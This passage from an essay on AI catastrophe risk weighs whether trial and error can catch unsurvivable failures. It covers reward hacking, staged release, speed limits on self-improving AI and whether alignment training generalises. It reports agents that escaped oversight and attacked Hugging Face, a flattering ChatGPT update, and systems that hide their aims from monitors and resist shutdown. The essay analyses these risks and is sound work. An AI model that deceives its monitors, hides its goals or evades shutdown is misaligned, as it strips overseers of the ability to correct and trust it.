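Bengio and colleagues describe two common reasons for thinking that loss of control will not end in catastrophe: AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Sceptics can also point out that the scenarios lack detail. Chin notes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover usually don't spell out the physical steps, and the pathway he models comes from a work of fiction. Sienicki and Sienicki add that explaining how civilisation might collapse is not enough to explain human extinction, because people live in many places and some depend little on modern infrastructure.

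A long chain of steps does make a scenario less likely, but by how much depends on whether the steps are linked. Suppose a scenario has five steps:

- If each has an independent 1-in-5 chance, the whole chain has a chance of 1 in 3,125.
- If the first has a 1-in-5 chance and each later step then has a 3-in-5 chance, the whole chain has a chance of about 1 in 39.

Links of this kind are plausible for AI, since a system that could deceive its monitors would probably also be better at avoiding shutdown. A link between the collapse of governments and the death of every person is less plausible.

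Another sceptical argument is that AI failures so far have been minor and fixable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) agree that this describes most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed goal defined by outcomes does far worse than no useful system. In their model, the danger comes from competence, since random or simple behaviour is safe. A coding agent that makes haphazard changes to a power grid's software will rarely get one accepted, whereas a very capable agent could find an extreme way to score well on its objective.

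If this is right, years of harmless mistakes by weaker systems are poor evidence about stronger ones. But the proof assumes that the system's goal never changes, that its designers cannot supply enough information to make that goal safe, and that the system knows its environment very well. Developers can revise goals and restrict what a system may do. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

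The sceptics' case is strongest on extinction, because nobody has evidence of the final steps towards it. It is weaker on a disaster that one country could not recover from, because that would take fewer steps and some of the early ones have already happened. For example, an AI developer lost track of what hundreds of its agents were doing, and those agents broke into another company.

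## What remains of trial and error if one failure might not be survivable?

Developers who can't rule out an unsurvivable loss can still try a technology on a small scale before using it everywhere. How much this helps depends on how much harm the trial itself could do. Suppose that full use of a technology yields 100, and that there is a 5 percent chance of a flaw that causes a loss of 1,000. Using it everywhere at once has an expected value of 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. Suppose instead that developers first use it at 1 percent of full scale, which yields 1. If there is a flaw, the trial always reveals it and they abandon the technology.

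- If harm shrinks with the trial, the flaw costs only 10, and trying first is worth 1 + 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 10 = 95.5.
- If the trial can cause the full harm, trying first is worth 1 + 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 46.

A trial that can cause the full harm is worth less than no trial, because the flaw causes a loss of 1,000 either way and developers who stop afterwards also lose the benefits. This calculation treats the loss as one that gains elsewhere can offset. If 1,000 represents a loss nobody survives, comparing the chances of suffering it is more useful. A trial that does only small-scale harm cuts that chance from 5 percent to zero, while one that can cause the full harm leaves it at 5 percent.

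Real trials also miss flaws. Suppose a smaller trial does less harm, but it reveals the flaw only one time in ten and does no harm the other nine. Developers who go ahead whenever they see nothing wrong then get about 55 and face a 4.5 percent chance of the full loss.

### What happens to a learner that tries everything

A learner that insists on finding out everything will eventually run a trial that destroys it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a version of this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* for reinforcement learners, which learn from rewards as Plaut's algorithms do. Like Plaut, they dropped the common assumption that a learner can recover from every mistake. They studied agents guaranteed to become optimal in every environment a computer could simulate. "Optimal" is a weak standard here, because an agent only has to do as well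 as possible from wherever it has ended up, even if that is a trap.

The proof has two steps:

1. Take any plan that the agent has tried a certain number of times. There is a conceivable world, consistent with everything the agent has seen, in which one more try would bring the highest reward forever. An agent that must do well in every conceivable world can't ignore that one, so it keeps trying every plan.
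2. If some plan has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving repeated tries shrinks towards zero.

With probability 1, the agent is therefore either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can no longer reach any dangerous state has lost much of what it could do. The theorem assumes that no course of action brings near-perfect rewards forever, but the known agents with this guarantee end up the same way without it.

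No society needs such a guarantee. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly, and never tested it. An agent that weighs what it could lose by exploring also eventually stops exploring. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 0.5 and an uncertain one worth either 1 or nothing. Trying the uncertain action at the start raises the agent's expected reward from 0.50 to 0.59. After a failure at the hundredth step, another try is no longer worth it, so the agent never learns whether the action would have given a reward later.

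Cohen and colleagues propose a safer way to explore, in which the agent lets a mentor choose the action whenever it needs to learn something. The agent consults the mentor less and less over time and ends up doing at least as well as the mentor. The mentor need not be an expert, but must be someone who can be trusted to avoid dangerous actions. A student pilot can find such a mentor, but the developers of an AI system much more capable than people cannot, because nobody has yet operated such a system.

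### Learning by using and learning by waiting

Economists who model AI adoption disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to hurry or to wait. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that people discover harm only by using the technology and that wider use makes them more likely to notice it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology yields 100 in each of two periods but has a 15 percent chance of being harmful, in which case full use does 1,000 of damage each period. People who adopt it fully expect to lose 50 in the first period. But they also find out whether it is harmful, so they can drop it if it is and gain 100 in the second period if it isn't. The second period is worth 0.85 × 100 = 85, and the two together are worth 35. Full use is worth trying if the chance of harm is below about 18 percent, whereas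 people who could learn nothing should refuse it above 10 percent. (The formula in Gans's draft has a sign error and would put the limit at 22 percent.)

This argument for haste depends on people being able to stop. If they can never reduce their use, and the chance of harm is 8 percent, the best plan in Gans's model is to start at about 64 percent of full use and wait for the first results.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn as time passes, however little they use the technology. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random moment, and some industries may then be unable to go back to the old technology. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming. If that chance starts at 10 percent, and a disaster would take ten years to arrive on average, ten years without one reduce it to about 4 percent. Industries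 should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least damage.

Their model also implies, surprisingly, that if the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly. A more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay sacrifices little compared with such large long-run gains.

Gans compares both kinds of learning with a world in which nobody learns. In the table, optimists are people who would adopt the technology on present estimates, and pessimists are those who would not.

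| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, some pessimists start sooner |
| In the laboratory, with time | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

AI developers learn in both ways. OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT had become too flattering only after releasing the update, while the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. In both models, harm also grows in proportion to use, as in the first sum in this section. Neither model covers a technology whose first small trial could do the full damage, which is what worries people most about advanced AI.

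The adaptive speed limit proposed in *Technology Speed Limits* allows for both kinds of learning. It gives the best worst-case result when a regulator faces a single company that cannot reverse its use of a technology, even if the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm. The company can always go slower, and in the model it does so only when caution also benefits society. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), recommends a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on experiments, similar to the sandboxes in which some regulators let firms try out financial products. These results do not address a race between several companies.

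### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that a small trial cannot protect people from a sufficiently advanced AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that companies train AI systems without understanding what goals the training produces. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, and must then rely on those methods for the first system that is strong enough. If that system has the wrong goals, they say, it will not let anyone correct it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their designers intend, has to succeed on the "first critical try". He and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but cannot reach in flight.

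Their argument allows for a long series of earlier failures and repairs. It assumes only that a failure becomes unrecoverable above some level of capability, and that methods that work below that level may not work above it. Häfele reasoned similarly about reactors, but no reactor accident could have killed everyone who might learn from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further and hold that present methods would almost certainly fail, so they want governments to stop the development of such systems everywhere. But the two premises show only that success below the critical level is weak evidence about what happens above it, which makes it hard to be confident of failure as well as success.

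### Ordinary correction and release in steps

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They expect companies to give a system control of important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones, so failures should appear while they are still small. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning many independent defenders and the ability to recover. For example, they would rather rely on email filters to stop AI-written scams than on every AI model refusing to write them. They oppose restricting AI to a few companies, partly because that would create single points of failure. Wildavsky made a similar argument about large organisations.

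*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the dispute over how quickly AI will spread. People who expect slow adoption point to regulatory approval, legal liability and the work of reorganising a company. They also note that electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. People who expect fast adoption reply that AI, unlike electricity, might solve the problems that slow its own adoption.

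Slow adoption would limit the harm from systems that customers use, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were taking a test and no customer had to trust them first. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for accidents in hospitals and banks than for accidents inside AI companies.

The companies defend releasing their models in steps on similar grounds. *How we think about safety and alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the first human-level AI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems rather than a sudden leap. On this view, each release reveals misuses and faults that testers did not foresee, and gives society time to adapt. Small steps also keep each new system close to the last one tested, whereas a company that kept its models secret for years would eventually release something much further from anything the public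 had experience with.

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that passing a fixed set of tests can give developers false confidence, because the world keeps changing. They want developers to keep exposing systems to rare and difficult events, in simulations or on a small scale, where the systems can fail and recover. They call catastrophic surprises inevitable, but the theorem they cite proves only that, in all but the simplest settings, a system could have mistaken beliefs that make a disastrous plan look best.

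Releasing models in steps does not limit how companies use them internally. A company can put a new model to work on designing the next one as soon as training ends, before the public has used it. The steps between public releases may then look small while the company moves much faster. Companies also earn money from releases, so they have a reason to find the argument for releasing in steps convincing.

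### Slowing down to check

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. They did not yet ask for a slowdown, but wrote that the world may need the option to buy time and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what misaligned agents might do if they were more capable. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a group of such agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a slowdown would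 have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the overall pace of AI development. Amodei still opposes a pause, arguing that it would be infeasible and might let authoritarian states build AI first.

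Anthropic has adopted a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

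The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly short. Häggström had compared the first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the new speed becomes 85. The post supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. The waits then add up as follows:

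- At 14 days each: 84 days, or 12 weeks
- At 60 to 90 days each: 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months

Only the longer waits come close to the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Even these totals are upper limits on the time gained, because researchers can keep working with older models in the meantime. Anthropic's rule also binds only Anthropic, so it mainly tests whether such a rule is workable.

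### Do survivable failures come first, and do they look like the fatal one?

Small failures are usually more common than large ones, so a small one will probably happen first. If survivable failures are 25 times as common as fatal ones, and neither rate changes, the chance that a fatal one comes first is 1 in 26, or about 4 percent. Learning from precursors, as the nuclear industry does, depends on this pattern. But both rates can change whenever developers train a more capable model. For some dangers, a smaller trial also doesn't mean less harm. The first successful release of a contagious pathogen could be disastrous.

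We can learn how to prevent a fatal failure from a survivable one only if the two have something in common. The Hugging Face attack in July is evidence that they can, since an attack that did lasting damage would probably include many of the same steps. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic, which makes it less likely that the attack was a fluke.

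An example from Marklund and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that small failures always teach us about catastrophic ones. A robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal rearranges the world to suit it. A researcher could study many falls without learning anything about the second robot. Today's AI agents are somewhere between the two, since they can already plan an attack but have not been able to resist shutdown for long.

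Yudkowsky and Soares object more specifically that a system that wanted to take over, and understood that people would shut it down if they noticed, would have reason to behave well until it could win. The failures people see would then come mainly from systems too weak or careless to hide them. The agents in the July attack left plenty of evidence, including their own message board. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that developers can look for deception as they look for any other fault, and that a system has to prove itself in many settings before anyone gives it much power. But developers have already found misbehaviour that their monitors missed, so a lack of visible failures is weak evidence of safety.

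The evidence for trial and error is therefore strongest for failures in which a system openly does the wrong thing. It is much weaker for a system that can hide its aims, because a good record could mean either that its aims are good or that it is hiding bad ones.

### Do corrections carry over to new situations?

Finding a flaw early is of little use if the repair fails later. In the calculation at the start of this section, developers abandoned the technology once they found the flaw. If they repair it and go ahead instead, they gain 100 either way but lose 1,000 if the repair fails. They break even when the repair has a 90 percent chance of working, and they would need to be much more certain if the loss were unsurvivable. Repairs can fail even in familiar conditions, as Waymo's fix for closed freeways did within six months.

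For AI models, the hard question is whether training that corrects bad behaviour in one setting also corrects it in others. Kutasov and colleagues, in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), tested this on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. They trained a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, and the model's own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a separate test of fictional dilemmas. It also helped to train models on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. But training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results only on that test, not on separate audits.

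Seven months later, Jack Lindsey gave a less hopeful account in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious correction, training on the cases that went wrong, did not carry over. They succeeded with training that dealt with the reasons for good behaviour, and they measured that success with one main test on models that are now out of date. Lindsey's statement is a general judgement about many attempts, not a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show that the better methods fail. Together, the accounts suggest that developers can sometimes make a correction carry over, but should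 check it in settings unlike the training before assuming that it has.

A slowdown would therefore achieve most if researchers used the extra time to find corrections that carry over to new models, and tested them on those models without changing them. If they only train away each failure as it appears, they may end up with models that do no more than pass every known test. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's approach would be enough in any case. He argues that careful work and moderate caution solve most of the problems of today's systems but would not make much more capable ones safe.

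Researchers can partly test that objection by applying the same correction to each new generation of models. Suppose the correction holds for all six generations in Häggström's example. Even if each generation were an equally hard test, six successes would only rule out a failure chance above about 39 percent per generation. The generation that matters most would probably be a harder test than the six before it.
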